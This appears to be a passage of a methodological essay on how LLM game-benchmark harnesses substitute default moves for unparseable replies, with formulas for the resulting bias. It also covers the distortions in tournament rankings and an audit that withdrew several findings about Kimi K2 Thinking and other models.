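| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and the one who wins more fields takes the round | Two invalid moves in a row lose the game | 8.5% |
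| Codenames | Two teams of two find their words on a board from one-word clues | An illegal clue loses the game at once, and other malformed moves can cost a turn | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Six players with hidden roles, similar to Werewolf | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player, and the harness silently corrects other invalid moves | 50.3% |

The error rates in the last column aren't comparable, because each rule determines which errors are recorded. The zero for the prisoner's dilemma partly reflects the automatic substitution, and the Codenames figure probably leaves out some failures as well. All 339 recorded Codenames errors are illegal clues, mostly for giving away a hidden word. But in a sample game that the organisers print, the harness displays a message that a player "did not provide a valid guess" and skips the team's turn.

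The errors also differ in kind. An illegal clue is readable text that breaks a rule, so it is some evidence of how well the agent plays Codenames. In Colonel Blotto, 89.6% of the final-stage failures were replies that the harness couldn't parse, and in Secret Mafia 79.7% were. The organisers explain the Secret Mafia errors mainly by agents losing track of the game, for example by trying to protect a player who was already out. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their own breakdown most of the errors were replies that the harness couldn't parse, not readable moves that broke a rule.

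Agents became more reliable between the first and final stages. The share of games with at least one error fell from 85.4% to 38.6% in Codenames and from 77.9% to 50.3% in Secret Mafia. The errors in final-stage Secret Mafia games still affected the rankings.

### Winning because someone else failed

The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which starts every player at 25 and adjusts the rating after each game according to how surprising the result was. Because the calculation uses only the result, an agent that wins by an opponent's forfeit gains rating as if it had outplayed that opponent. The organisers call this the error-survival confound, because a high rank can mean either that an agent is good at the game or that it stayed in the game while others failed.

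The effect was very strong in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's agent, which ranked first in the small-model division, made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129, and at least one opponent forfeited in 61. Tungsten's second-place agent made errors in 10 of its 132 games, and its opponents made errors in 131. Each agent had only one game without any errors. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so the players had hardly begun to accuse, deceive or investigate one another.

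These figures look odd because about half of all final-stage games of Secret Mafia had no recorded error. Those error-free games must have been mostly among other agents. The organisers say a small group of models produced an unusually large number of errors, and one of them, Phoenix, made errors in 111 of its 132 games. A good rating therefore depended partly on meeting opponents like Phoenix and outlasting them.

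The total rewards also suggest this. An agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the small-model agents in Secret Mafia ended up with positive ratings but total rewards close to zero. The organisers acknowledge that this is partly expected when a system pairs agents of similar strength, but they think the errors contributed too.

Codenames is harder to judge. Only 39% to 45% of games were free of errors among the three leading small-model agents, so avoiding illegal clues clearly helps an agent's ranking. But giving a clue without revealing the answer is a large part of the game, so it is reasonable for an agent that can't do it to lose. However, its opponent also gets credit for a win it may have done little to earn.

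The organisers regard Colonel Blotto as relatively free of errors, and the top three small-model agents caused no forfeits in 446 games. But the fifth-placed agent, from the team Odyssean, forfeited 77 of its 79 games, which accounts for most of the roughly 125 errors recorded in the game's final stage. The fourth-placed agent, Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), and 71 of its games ended when the opponent forfeited. If each of those forfeits counted as a win, as the rules imply, Corleone won only 2 of the 112 games that both players completed.

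So even with an error rate of 8.5% for the game as a whole, an agent could owe almost all its wins to other agents' invalid moves. Odyssean's rating is also hard to interpret, because it played only two games to the end, far too few to show whether it could allocate units sensibly.

### The organisers' warning signs

For competitions of this kind, the organisers propose checking what share of games contain an error and how far a game typically gets, relative to its expected length, before an error ends it. If more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median termination comes before half the expected length, they advise reading an agent's rank as robustness to its opponents' failures rather than strategic skill.

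Secret Mafia meets both conditions. Codenames exceeds 30%, but its failures come later relative to game length, which fits the organisers' view of it as an intermediate case. The organisers expect the checks to work elsewhere, but the thresholds reproduce an ordering they had already found in the same four games, so for now the numbers are best treated as a rule of thumb.

Both checks also miss some failures. They apply to a game as a whole, so they wouldn't have flagged Corleone's record in Colonel Blotto. They can't flag the prisoner's dilemma, because the harness there records no errors and never ends a game early. An agent that failed at every decision would look like an unusually trusting player. The organisers count this game among their two most interpretable, but that judgement depends partly on a rule that keeps errors out of the statistics.

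Win rates don't show whether an agent lost because of failed replies or bad strategy. In the small-model division, In2AI's agent won 97.9% of its prisoner's dilemma games and RLGaming's won 1.9%. RLGaming's poor record could come from failed replies that the harness turned into cooperation, which opponents then exploited. Bad strategy is the likelier explanation, because RLGaming reported that its trained agents tended towards constant defection. Checking the released logs could settle which explanation is right.

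To make future results depend less on errors, the organisers released a fixed set of opponents with high ratings and few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them. In Secret Mafia, these opponents had forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games, compared with 33% for Phoenix, so a new agent has much less chance of rising by outlasting them. Reliable opponents don't solve the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because the new agent's own invalid moves would still count as cooperation under the competition's rules.

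## How far can a default action shift measured cooperation?

When each move stands alone, three numbers determine how far such substitutions distort a cooperation rate.

Suppose a harness requests n moves. In a share v of them, the valid share, it recovers the model's own choice. The remaining 1 − v are default actions. Let p be the cooperation rate among the valid replies, and let d be 0 if the harness records a defection after a failure, 1 if it records cooperation, and 1/2 (on average) if it flips a coin. The valid replies supply n·v·p cooperative moves and the default actions supply n·(1 − v)·d. Dividing by n gives the recorded cooperation rate:

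r = v·p + (1 − v)·d.

Two hypothetical models both cooperate in 90% of their valid replies. The first always gives a move the harness can parse, and the second does so 80% of the time. The first scores 0.90 under any default. The second scores 0.72 if the harness records failures as defections, 0.82 if it picks a move by coin flip, and 0.92 if it records failures as cooperation, which puts it slightly ahead of the first.

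Subtracting p from both sides gives the error, r − p = (1 − v)(d − p). Under a defect default, the error is therefore largest for the most cooperative models. If a fifth of replies fail, the recorded rate is 0.18 too low for a model with p = 0.9 and 0.02 too low for a model with p = 0.1. The recorded rate also can't exceed v, so Kimi K2 Thinking, with 78% of its replies empty, could not have scored above 0.22 even if it had cooperated in all the others.

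For models that rarely cooperate, defaulting to cooperation can distort the measured cooperation rate more than defaulting to defection. *CoopEval* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four social dilemmas. With no history or contract to rely on, all but the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Recording parsing failures as defections would hardly change that result, but if a fifth of a model's replies failed and were recorded as cooperation, it would get a cooperation rate of 0.20 without ever choosing to cooperate.

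The formula also works for amounts. If a model contributes 12 units on average when its reply is valid, and the harness enters zero for the 20% of replies that fail, the recorded average is 9.6.

### False treatment effects

Researchers often care less about a model's cooperation rate than about what changes it. Suppose the unreliable model's failures all occur in one experimental condition, say a longer prompt that makes it reason past its token limit. The model cooperates in 90% of valid replies with either prompt, but its recorded rate falls from 0.90 with the shorter prompt to 0.72 with the longer one, so the longer prompt appears to make it less cooperative.

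In general, the recorded difference between two conditions is

Δr = v̄·Δp + (p̄ − d)·Δv,

where Δ means the change from one condition to the other and a bar means the average of the two. The part with Δp reflects a change in what the model chose, scaled down by the failures. The part with Δv comes from the failures alone, and here it accounts for the whole drop of 0.18.

A significance test won't show whether the default action caused a difference in cooperation. Ye and colleagues run 30 episodes of ten rounds per condition, or 300 moves per player. If those moves were independent, a difference between cooperation rates of 0.90 and 0.72 would be nearly six standard errors from zero. Running more episodes would make the false effect look more certain.

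When the default action is defection, parsing failures can also hide a real increase in cooperation. If a prompt raises cooperation among valid replies from 0.75 to 0.90 but lowers the valid share from 1.0 to 0.8, the recorded cooperation rate falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

In trials of treatments for smoking, researchers usually count participants who don't report back as smokers, which closely parallels assigning a default action. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) estimate in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* that about 80% of reports on such trials do this. They reanalysed a trial in which the outcome was missing for 28% of the control group and 18% of the treated group. When they left those people out, the odds of smoking in the treated group were 0.71 times those in the control group. Counting them as smokers lowered the ratio to 0.62, making the treatment look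 better, partly because more of the control group was missing. Neither result was statistically significant. When they made different assumptions about the missing people in each group, the ratio ranged from 0.40 to 1.05, though more moderate assumptions changed it much less.

The rule that counts missing participants as smokers has at least some evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues cite a hospital trial whose researchers telephoned the people who had missed appointments and reported that all of them had gone back to smoking. Defaulting to defection would need similar evidence that models were about to defect when their replies failed to parse.

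### What the failed replies could have contained

Even without that evidence, the data limit what the answer could be. Let w be the unknown cooperation rate the failed replies would have shown if they had been readable. The full rate is then v·p + (1 − v)·w. Since w must lie between 0 and 1, the full rate must lie between

v·p and v·p + (1 − v).

For the unreliable model, the bounds are 0.72 and 0.92. Horowitz and Manski (1995) derive bounds of this kind for surveys that some people don't answer, where an exact figure would usually require untestable assumptions about the missing answers. Coppock et al. (2017) trace worst-case bounds back at least to 1950, and *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applies them to invalid answers from language models.

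The width of the interval is 1 − v, the share of replies that failed to parse, and collecting more episodes at the same failure rate doesn't narrow it. The reliable model's 0.90 falls inside the unreliable model's interval, so we can't tell from these data which model is more cooperative. A harness that defaults to defection reports the bottom of the interval as its estimate of the cooperation rate.

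An alternative is to report p, the cooperation rate among valid replies only. This is correct when w = p, as expected if failure is unrelated to the model's intended move. A server that drops requests at random would meet that condition, and statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".

A weaker condition can be enough. Data are missing at random when failure is unrelated to the missing value once the observed information is taken into account. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define this as a conditional independence. For a single move it amounts to

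Pr(failure | intended move, observed record) = Pr(failure | observed record).

Under this condition, p can still be wrong, but it can be corrected. Suppose a model cooperates in 90% of rounds after its partner has cooperated, and all its replies in those rounds are valid. After its partner has defected, it would cooperate in 30% of rounds, but half of its replies run out of tokens. In 100 rounds of each kind, it produces 150 valid replies, of which 105 are cooperative, so p is 0.70. If every reply were valid, the rate would be 0.60. Weighting each situation's cooperation rate by its number of rounds, instead of its number of valid replies, recovers 0.60.

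Data are missing not at random when failure still depends on the intended move after that adjustment. If a model reasons for longer before betraying a partner than before cooperating, a tight token limit removes betrayals more often than cooperation, and p overstates how often the model cooperates. If it reasons for longer before forgiving a partner, p understates cooperation.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives safety refusals and exceeded rate limits as examples of data missing completely at random. That is plausible for many rate limits but doubtful for refusals, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to judge a donor more often when the donor hadn't helped. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, treats refusals as not missing completely at random. In one task, one of its judges declined a quarter of the items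 and another declined none of them. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered, so an analysis of only the answered items may compare different sets of items under each wording.

Researchers can't tell from the recorded moves which condition holds. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about smokers, where the data contain no information about how the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. Researchers have to argue from how the failures arose, as Mathur and colleagues also recommend. They warn against adjusting for every available variable, because some adjustments introduce bias. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, including income pulled the estimated effects towards zero. So researchers shouldn't automatically adjust for everything the harness logged.

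### When a false defection provokes real ones

Everything so far takes the history of the game as given, but players in a repeated game respond to default actions.

In the invented episode at the start, A's empty reply in round 4 led B to defect once, and A did not retaliate. Suppose instead that both models play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A is then recorded as defecting in rounds 4, 6, 8 and 10, and B in rounds 5, 7 and 9. One empty reply has reduced the pair's cooperation rate from 1.00 to 0.65. The bounds derived above would run only from 0.65 to 0.70, because just one of the 20 replies failed. They allow for either move in that reply, but not for its effect on later replies.

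Now let failures occur throughout. Each intended cooperation becomes a recorded defection with probability e. Write cₜ for the probability that a player's recorded move in round t is cooperation. Both players intend to cooperate in round 1, so c₁ = 1 − e. In any later round, a player intends to cooperate only if its partner's last recorded move was cooperation, which has probability cₜ₋₁, and the move reaches the record intact with probability 1 − e. Hence cₜ = (1 − e)·cₜ₋₁, and

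cₜ = (1 − e)^t.

With e = 0.05, expected cooperation falls from 0.95 in round 1 to 0.60 in round 10, averaging about 0.76 over the ten rounds. Without retaliation, the same failures would have left the average at 0.95. Neither player ever chooses to defect first, but a researcher could easily read the steady decline as a loss of trust or as exploitation near the end of the game.

Removing the failed replies raises the average cooperation rate only from 0.76 to about 0.80, because the retaliatory defections are valid replies and stay in the data. This assumes that intended defections also fail at the 5% rate, which doesn't alter the record because the harness enters a defection anyway. Each player then averages 0.5 failed replies and about 1.9 readable defections per episode, and all the readable defections are retaliation.

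In this example, failure is unrelated to the intended move, so the usual condition for trusting p holds. The 0.80 accurately describes how the players chose in the histories they faced, but it underestimates how often they would have cooperated without the failures, since both would then have cooperated in every round.

The drop in measured cooperation also depends on the failure rate and the length of the game. Over ten rounds, average cooperation is 0.95 with a failure rate of 1% and 0.59 with a rate of 10%. At 5%, extending the game from ten rounds to fifteen lowers the average from 0.76 to 0.68 with the same players.

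The size of the shift also depends on the opponent. Ye and colleagues have models play against copies of themselves and against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates. A tit-for-tat player with a 5% failure rate would have an average cooperation rate of 0.95 against the program that always cooperates, about 0.86 against an error-free tit-for-tat program, and 0.76 against its own copy. A researcher could mistake that pattern for a model being especially hostile to copies of itself.

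### Forgiveness and errors in both directions

How far a false defection spreads depends on how the players respond to it. The table gives average cooperation over ten rounds for pairs that use the same strategy, with a 5% parsing failure rate and defection as the default action. Without failures, every entry would be 1.00.

| What both players do | As recorded | Valid replies only |
|---|---|---|
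| Always cooperate | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Play tit-for-tat but forgive a third of defections | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Play strict tit-for-tat | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Defect for good after either player's first defection | 0.63 | 0.66 |

These are idealised strategies, not measurements of any model. But game theorists have studied how such strategies cope with errors, which they call noise, for decades. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and that some unconditional generosity can remedy this without inviting exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives his formula for how often to forgive a defection:

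g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so a player should forgive a third of defections. (The encyclopedia puts the figure at 25%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

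Much of this work assumes that errors flip moves in both directions. In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), a player who means to cooperate with probability q and errs with probability ε actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). A defect default never turns an intended defection into cooperation, so the ε(1 − q) term drops out. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which runs a tournament between strategies written by language models, deliberately adds two-way noise to some matches by giving each move a 10% chance of being reversed.

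The direction of the errors makes little difference in a short game but a large difference in a long one. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players whose moves flip both ways 5% of the time average a cooperation rate of 0.79, compared with 0.76 when errors only produce defections. In a long game, two-way errors occasionally restart cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the players' average payoff approaches that of random play, which is 2.25 per round with these payoffs. With one-way errors, neither player cooperates again once both have defected in the same round, and each then gets 1 per round.

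Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, examined noise that shifts moves in only one direction. Errors that made moves more hostile set off staggered retaliation or permanent defection among easily provoked strategies. Friendlier errors could help forgiving strategies escape a run of retaliation, but also exposed them to exploitation. A cooperate default acts like these friendlier errors. With it, two tit-for-tat players would record perfect cooperation no matter how many of their replies failed to parse, so the cooperation rate would not show the failures.

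Players can also stop the retaliation through contrition, by accepting a punishment that their own defection provoked, as A did in the invented episode. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a contrite version of tit-for-tat restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. But a model whose move the harness has replaced would be contrite about a defection it did not choose, because an unlabelled default action appears in its prompt as its own choice.

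An experiment with people suggests that the mechanism isn't confined to simple programs. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) had participants decide over 53 rounds how many of ten coins to give a partner, which was in fact a computer program. In some conditions, the experimenters took two coins off a gift in eight of the rounds. Participants chose to give 7.20 coins on average without this interference and between 5.50 and 6.04 with it. These averages count gifts before any deduction, so the drop reflects a change in behaviour. It appeared when the partner matched each gift exactly, but the interference had no significant effect when the partner gave one coin more than it had received.

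The participants knew that the computer might alter some choices. A model usually receives only a list of moves, so it has less reason to treat a defection as accidental.

### How closely models resemble these strategies

Real models don't follow any of these rules exactly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five models' play with the nearest textbook strategy. Grok 4.20 departed from it in about 7% of rounds and GPT-5.4 Nano in about 21%. For models that depart about as often as GPT-5.4 Nano, the tit-for-tat calculation is at best a rough guide.

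The measurements of forgiveness still suggest that many models would retaliate. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), after a round in which the model cooperated and its opponent defected, OpenAI's model cooperated again 15.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.4%. In a tournament where a random player was always present, the figures were 23.4% and 11.0%, still well below Molander's one third. These averages probably understate how readily the models would forgive a single lapse by a usually cooperative partner, because they include opponents that really were hostile. The models are also now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an even harsher response from GPT-4, an older model, which defected permanently after one defection even if the other player resumed cooperating.

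When a harness records a parsing failure as a defection, it may also change how the failing model plays afterward. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, after rounds in which a model had defected and its opponent had cooperated, OpenAI's model returned to cooperation only 33.3% of the time, and Gemini about 20%. Tit-for-tat would always cooperate at that point. The models had chosen these defections, perhaps often because the opponent was easy to exploit, so the rates may not apply to defections the harness entered. But a model that reads its own record and tries to play consistently could keep defecting because of a move it didn't choose.

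Some of the tests in *CoopEval* show how a default action could affect players who weren't in the original round. In these tests, models change partners every round and see how each new partner behaved in recent rounds. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. If a harness recorded failed replies as defections, a model whose reply was cut off would appear to its next partner to have defected. That partner would probably defect in response, which would put a defection on its record too.

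## What did one audit find when it checked recorded moves against raw replies?

The Kimi K2 figures come from Pechon-Elkins and Chun's correction to their own work. Their first version ranked seven models on several kinds of strategic reasoning. They then compared the recorded moves with the raw transcripts and found that their harness had supplied thousands of the moves itself. Their second version withdraws or recalculates many of the results. Both versions are public, so readers can see which conclusions depended on default actions.

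### Five games and one output limit

The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They played 1,855 episodes of five games. Each pair of models, including each model paired with a copy of itself, played 10 to 18 episodes of each game. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens.

One game was the fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Another was a ten-round bluffing game in which each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and announces a number that is supposed to be at least as high as the one drawn. The higher announcement earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any announcement that reaches it. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. If the accusation is false, the accuser loses 2 points and the accused player gains 2.

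In a clue game, one player hints at one of six described scenes and predicts how confident the other will be in guessing it. In a word-matching game, two players start from different words and try to write the same word in the same round. The fifth game is a sealed-bid auction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun included it as a control because a player can bid well without working out what the opponent is thinking.

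The harness used a different default in each game, so the same silence could look like quite different behaviour.

| Game | What the harness recorded for an empty reply | How a silent model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defection | Ruthless |
| Bluffing game | An announcement of 1, with a challenge threshold of 5 | Honest, and easy to beat |
| Auction | A bid of half the player's private value | Perfectly calibrated |
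| Word matching | A leftover string, often the word "word" | In agreement with any partner that fails the same way |

### Matching each move to its reply

To make the correction, Pechon-Elkins and Chun built a validity mask that labels every recorded move as valid or invalid. A move is valid if it matches the action a researcher can recover from the raw reply. The mask rejects moves that the harness entered for empty replies or for truncated replies with no recoverable choice. It also rejects overwritten moves, where the model gave one answer and the parser stored another. An error log would usually miss those because the parser did find something to store.

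Each game's rating analysis excluded any model whose moves in that game were valid less than half the time. The table gives the percentage of moves that were valid.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Bluffing | Clue game | Word matching | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 89.9 |
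| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 14.0 | 76.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4 | 80.5 | 35.3 | 18.0 | Did not play |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 21.7 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 11.4 |

Kimi K2 fell below the 50% threshold in every game. In the bluffing game, 1,274 of its 1,280 moves were the default announcement. GPT-5-mini answered almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, but under the same token limit 1,101 of its bluffing moves were defaults. Choosing an announcement and a threshold together probably takes more reasoning than choosing between cooperation and defection. Checking GPT-5-mini only in the prisoner's dilemma would have missed the problem.

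Gemini 2.5 failed differently, with replies that often broke off mid-reasoning. The parser then searched the fragment for something that looked like a move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise caution about its results. The 50% rule is also lenient, since it keeps Gemini 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and bluffing analyses even though about a fifth of its moves failed in each.

### Cooperation by round

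The 400 prisoner's dilemma episodes produced 12,000 moves. For the round-by-round results, the correction counts any non-empty reply as valid, which is looser than the mask because it keeps Gemini 2.5's fragments.

| Rounds | Non-empty replies | Valid share | Cooperation, valid replies only | Cooperation, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,518 of 1,600 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.897 |
| 3–4 | 1,441 of 1,600 | 0.901 | 0.954 | 0.859 |
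| 5–6 | 1,398 of 1,600 | 0.874 | 0.938 | 0.820 |
| 7–8 | 1,368 of 1,600 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.795 |
| 9–10 | 1,361 of 1,600 | 0.851 | 0.894 | 0.761 |
| 11–15 | 3,397 of 4,000 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.760 |

If invalid replies default to defection, the recorded cooperation rate should equal the share of replies that are valid times the cooperation rate among those valid replies. For rounds 9 and 10, this gives 0.851 × 0.894 = 0.761, which matches the recorded rate. The other rows also match to within rounding.

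Between the first two rounds and rounds 9 and 10, recorded cooperation fell by 0.136, but cooperation among valid replies fell by only 0.051. The share of valid replies also fell. By the earlier formula, the extra empty replies account for about 0.09 of the recorded drop, or about two thirds of it. There were more empty replies because models ran out of tokens more often as the episode went on.

Kimi K2 produced nearly all of the empty replies: 1,498 of the 1,517 that the table implies. Between 584 and 603 of its 640 moves in the last five rounds were empty, so its recorded cooperation rate for those rounds couldn't have exceeded 9%.

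The first version reported that Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 77% to 5% and described this as "strategic defection timing". It supported the claim with a statistical model of players who usually, but not always, choose the option that pays more. For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the model gives

Pr(defect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·D)),

where D is how much more the player expects to earn by defecting. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and a higher λ means choices that follow the payoffs more closely. Since defecting always pays more within a round, a model that mostly defects gets a high λ, while one that mostly cooperates gets zero, the lowest value allowed. The first version estimated 1.10 for Kimi K2 and zero for the other six. In other words, the only model that looked strategically rational was the one that usually hadn't answered.

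Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both the estimate and the interpretation. They had also suggested that sustained cooperation might require explicit reasoning like Kimi K2's, an odd inference, since the model's recorded cooperation had almost vanished.

The valid-only column may still understate how cooperative the other models were. More than a quarter of the episodes had Kimi K2 on at least one side, and its partners saw a growing run of defections that Kimi K2 hadn't chosen. Recomputing the rates from episodes without Kimi K2 would show how much of the remaining decline was retaliation against those defections.

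### A match with theory that came from the defaults

In the bluffing game, the defaults made the models appear to have learned the theoretically correct strategy. In the first version, the calculated equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, had players who drew a low number (1, 2 or 3) bluffing 34.0% of the time. That version reported that the models bluffed 35.3% of the time by rounds 9 and 10, and counted this as a confirmed prediction.

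Both sides of that comparison were wrong. The exact equilibrium rate for low numbers is two thirds. One third is the rate across all numbers, and the first version had confused the two. As for the models, they bluffed in 51.5% of their 538 valid replies in those rounds. The harness never bluffed on behalf of a silent model, so adding its default moves brought the rate down to 34.4% of 806, close to the mistaken target. (The first version's 35.3% doesn't reproduce exactly under either method.)

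One comparison in its own tables hinted at the problem, with 1,099 rows from Claude Haiku and only 175 from Kimi K2. The rules forbid players from announcing a number lower than the one they drew. The harness didn't enforce this rule, but the analysis discarded announcements that broke it. Kimi K2's default announcement of 1 was therefore kept only when it had drawn a 1, which should happen about a sixth of the time. That probably explains most of the missing rows.

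Checking the statistical fit wouldn't have exposed the problem either. In the corrected analysis, Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested how well a single fitted bluffing rate predicted each model's choices in episodes held out from the fitting. The fitted rate gave Kimi K2's recorded choices a typical probability of about 96%, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku's. Kimi K2's recorded choices were easy to predict because the harness nearly always made the same choice for it.

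### Silence that looked like skill

In the auction, each of two players privately learns what the prize is worth to them, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the opponent bids half of its value, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50, so a player with value v expects to gain

(v − b) × b / 50.

This is largest at b = v/2, so bidding half one's value is the equilibrium strategy. The harness also entered that bid whenever it couldn't parse a reply. About 89% of Kimi K2's auction replies were unusable, and the harness scored each one as a perfect bid.

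In a test of skill, entering the right answer for every missing reply is at least as misleading as entering a bad one, and it may be harder to notice because nothing in the results looks strange. The right answer here is v/2, which someone choosing a default could easily consider a sensible, neutral bid.

The auction also had a second fallback, which took the first number in the text as the bid when the parser couldn't find a JSON object. If a model wrote that its value was 80 and it would bid 40, the harness recorded 80, a bid that earns nothing even if it wins. This fallback overwrote 1% to 11% of the bids by Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0, which had almost no failures elsewhere.

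In the word-matching game, text left over from parsing could count as agreement between players. The string "word" was the second most common word on which players converged, ending 62 episodes. More than four fifths of the moves by Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 were unusable in this game. The harness also gave both players the same score in every episode, so their ratings could never differ, however they played. The first version had concluded from these identical ratings that models find this kind of coordination trivially easy.

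The conclusion about the task itself held up better. In the 264 episodes where the parser could read every move, 99.6% of the pairs converged, 63% of them in the first round.

### How the defaults changed other models' ratings

The first version rated models with the Elo system, in which the winner takes rating points from the loser. Kimi K2 had the highest prisoner's dilemma rating at 1,886, and GPT-5-mini was second at 1,566.

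If Kimi K2 cooperates for three rounds and then returns twelve empty replies, which are recorded as defections, it beats a partner that always cooperates by 69 points to 9 and a tit-for-tat partner by 25 to 20. No partner could overtake it after round 3, because a player that defects never scores less than its opponent in that round.

The partner loses rating in both cases. GPT-4o-mini, which cooperated 99.5% of the time, had the lowest rating in the game at 1,320. A player that cooperative would also lose to any real defector, so the harness wasn't the only cause, but some of those losses came from moves that no model had chosen. In the bluffing game, the default favoured the opponents, since an announcement of 1 can never be the higher one. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 had the two highest ratings there, helped by episodes against Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini in which they faced little real opposition.

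This resembles the way agents in *MINDGAMES* gained from opponents' forfeits, except that these episodes ran to the end and looked normal. Removing Kimi K2 from the final ranking doesn't correct the other ratings unless the analysis also excludes the episodes Kimi K2 played.

The first version also interpreted the ratings as showing a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning, because models that did well in the clue game did badly in the bluffing game (a correlation of −0.95). Much of that supposed trade-off may have been a difference between models that ran out of tokens and models that didn't. The three models with failed replies in the clue game (Kimi K2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5) had the three highest ratings in that game and the three lowest in the bluffing game.

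The first version had tested whether the correlation depended on any single model by removing each in turn, and the correlation never weakened beyond −0.93. That test works well when one case is faulty, but here there were three, so removing any one of them left two in the data.

After the correction, only four models had enough valid moves in both games. The correlation across these four was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85. With four models, there are only 24 ways to match one set of ranks to another, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/24, or 0.083. No result could have been statistically significant at the 5% level, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun say that their data can't show whether the skills are related.

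### Missing data reported as zero

The correction also fixed an error unrelated to the token limit. The first version included a small experiment on prompt wording, in which two models played the bluffing game with the original prompt, a formal one and a minimal one. It reported that under both new prompts, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 0.59 to zero and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.08 to zero. It concluded that a narrative about claims and challenges determines whether models behave strategically.

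The zeros were missing data that the analysis code had counted as no bluffing. In the corrected analysis, Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under every prompt, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed far more under the new prompts, at 65% to 67%. The original finding was wrong for both models, and for GPT-4o-mini the effect was in the opposite direction.

This error is similar to a default action, but it happened after the episodes were over, so a better parser wouldn't have prevented it. All four zeros were reported with a standard error of zero, which is suspicious for a model that had bluffed at most opportunities under the original prompt.

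Some results still held after the audit. Among the models that reliably answered, bluffing rates ranged from 10.9% to 73.2%, so the game does reveal large differences between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models that answered cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time throughout.

### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

The audit covered only one collection of transcripts, made under a very low limit of 1,024 tokens. *The Copy Ceiling* considers any limit below 2,000 tokens unsafe for a reasoning model with a non-trivial prompt. A harness with a higher limit would probably have recorded far fewer defaults.

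The models are also out of date. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran the bluffing game with Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, it returned no empty replies. They withdrew a comparison between the two versions because the older one had hardly played. By August 2026, *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models make discoveries in games, was testing Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Truncation still affected GPT-5.5 in that benchmark, because the researchers used a hosted version with a context limit of 272,000 tokens instead of the model's full million.

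Several studies of repeated games report very few failures. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept 19,161 of 19,200 planned pairs of agents. Its error audit found 41 unreadable moves and one empty message, and did not change any of its 96 significance results. Those 42 bad replies were also far too few to produce the main effect, a drop in how often agents switched moves from 64% of rounds without communication to 19% with it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* excluded parsing failures, which were below 1% for every model and game.

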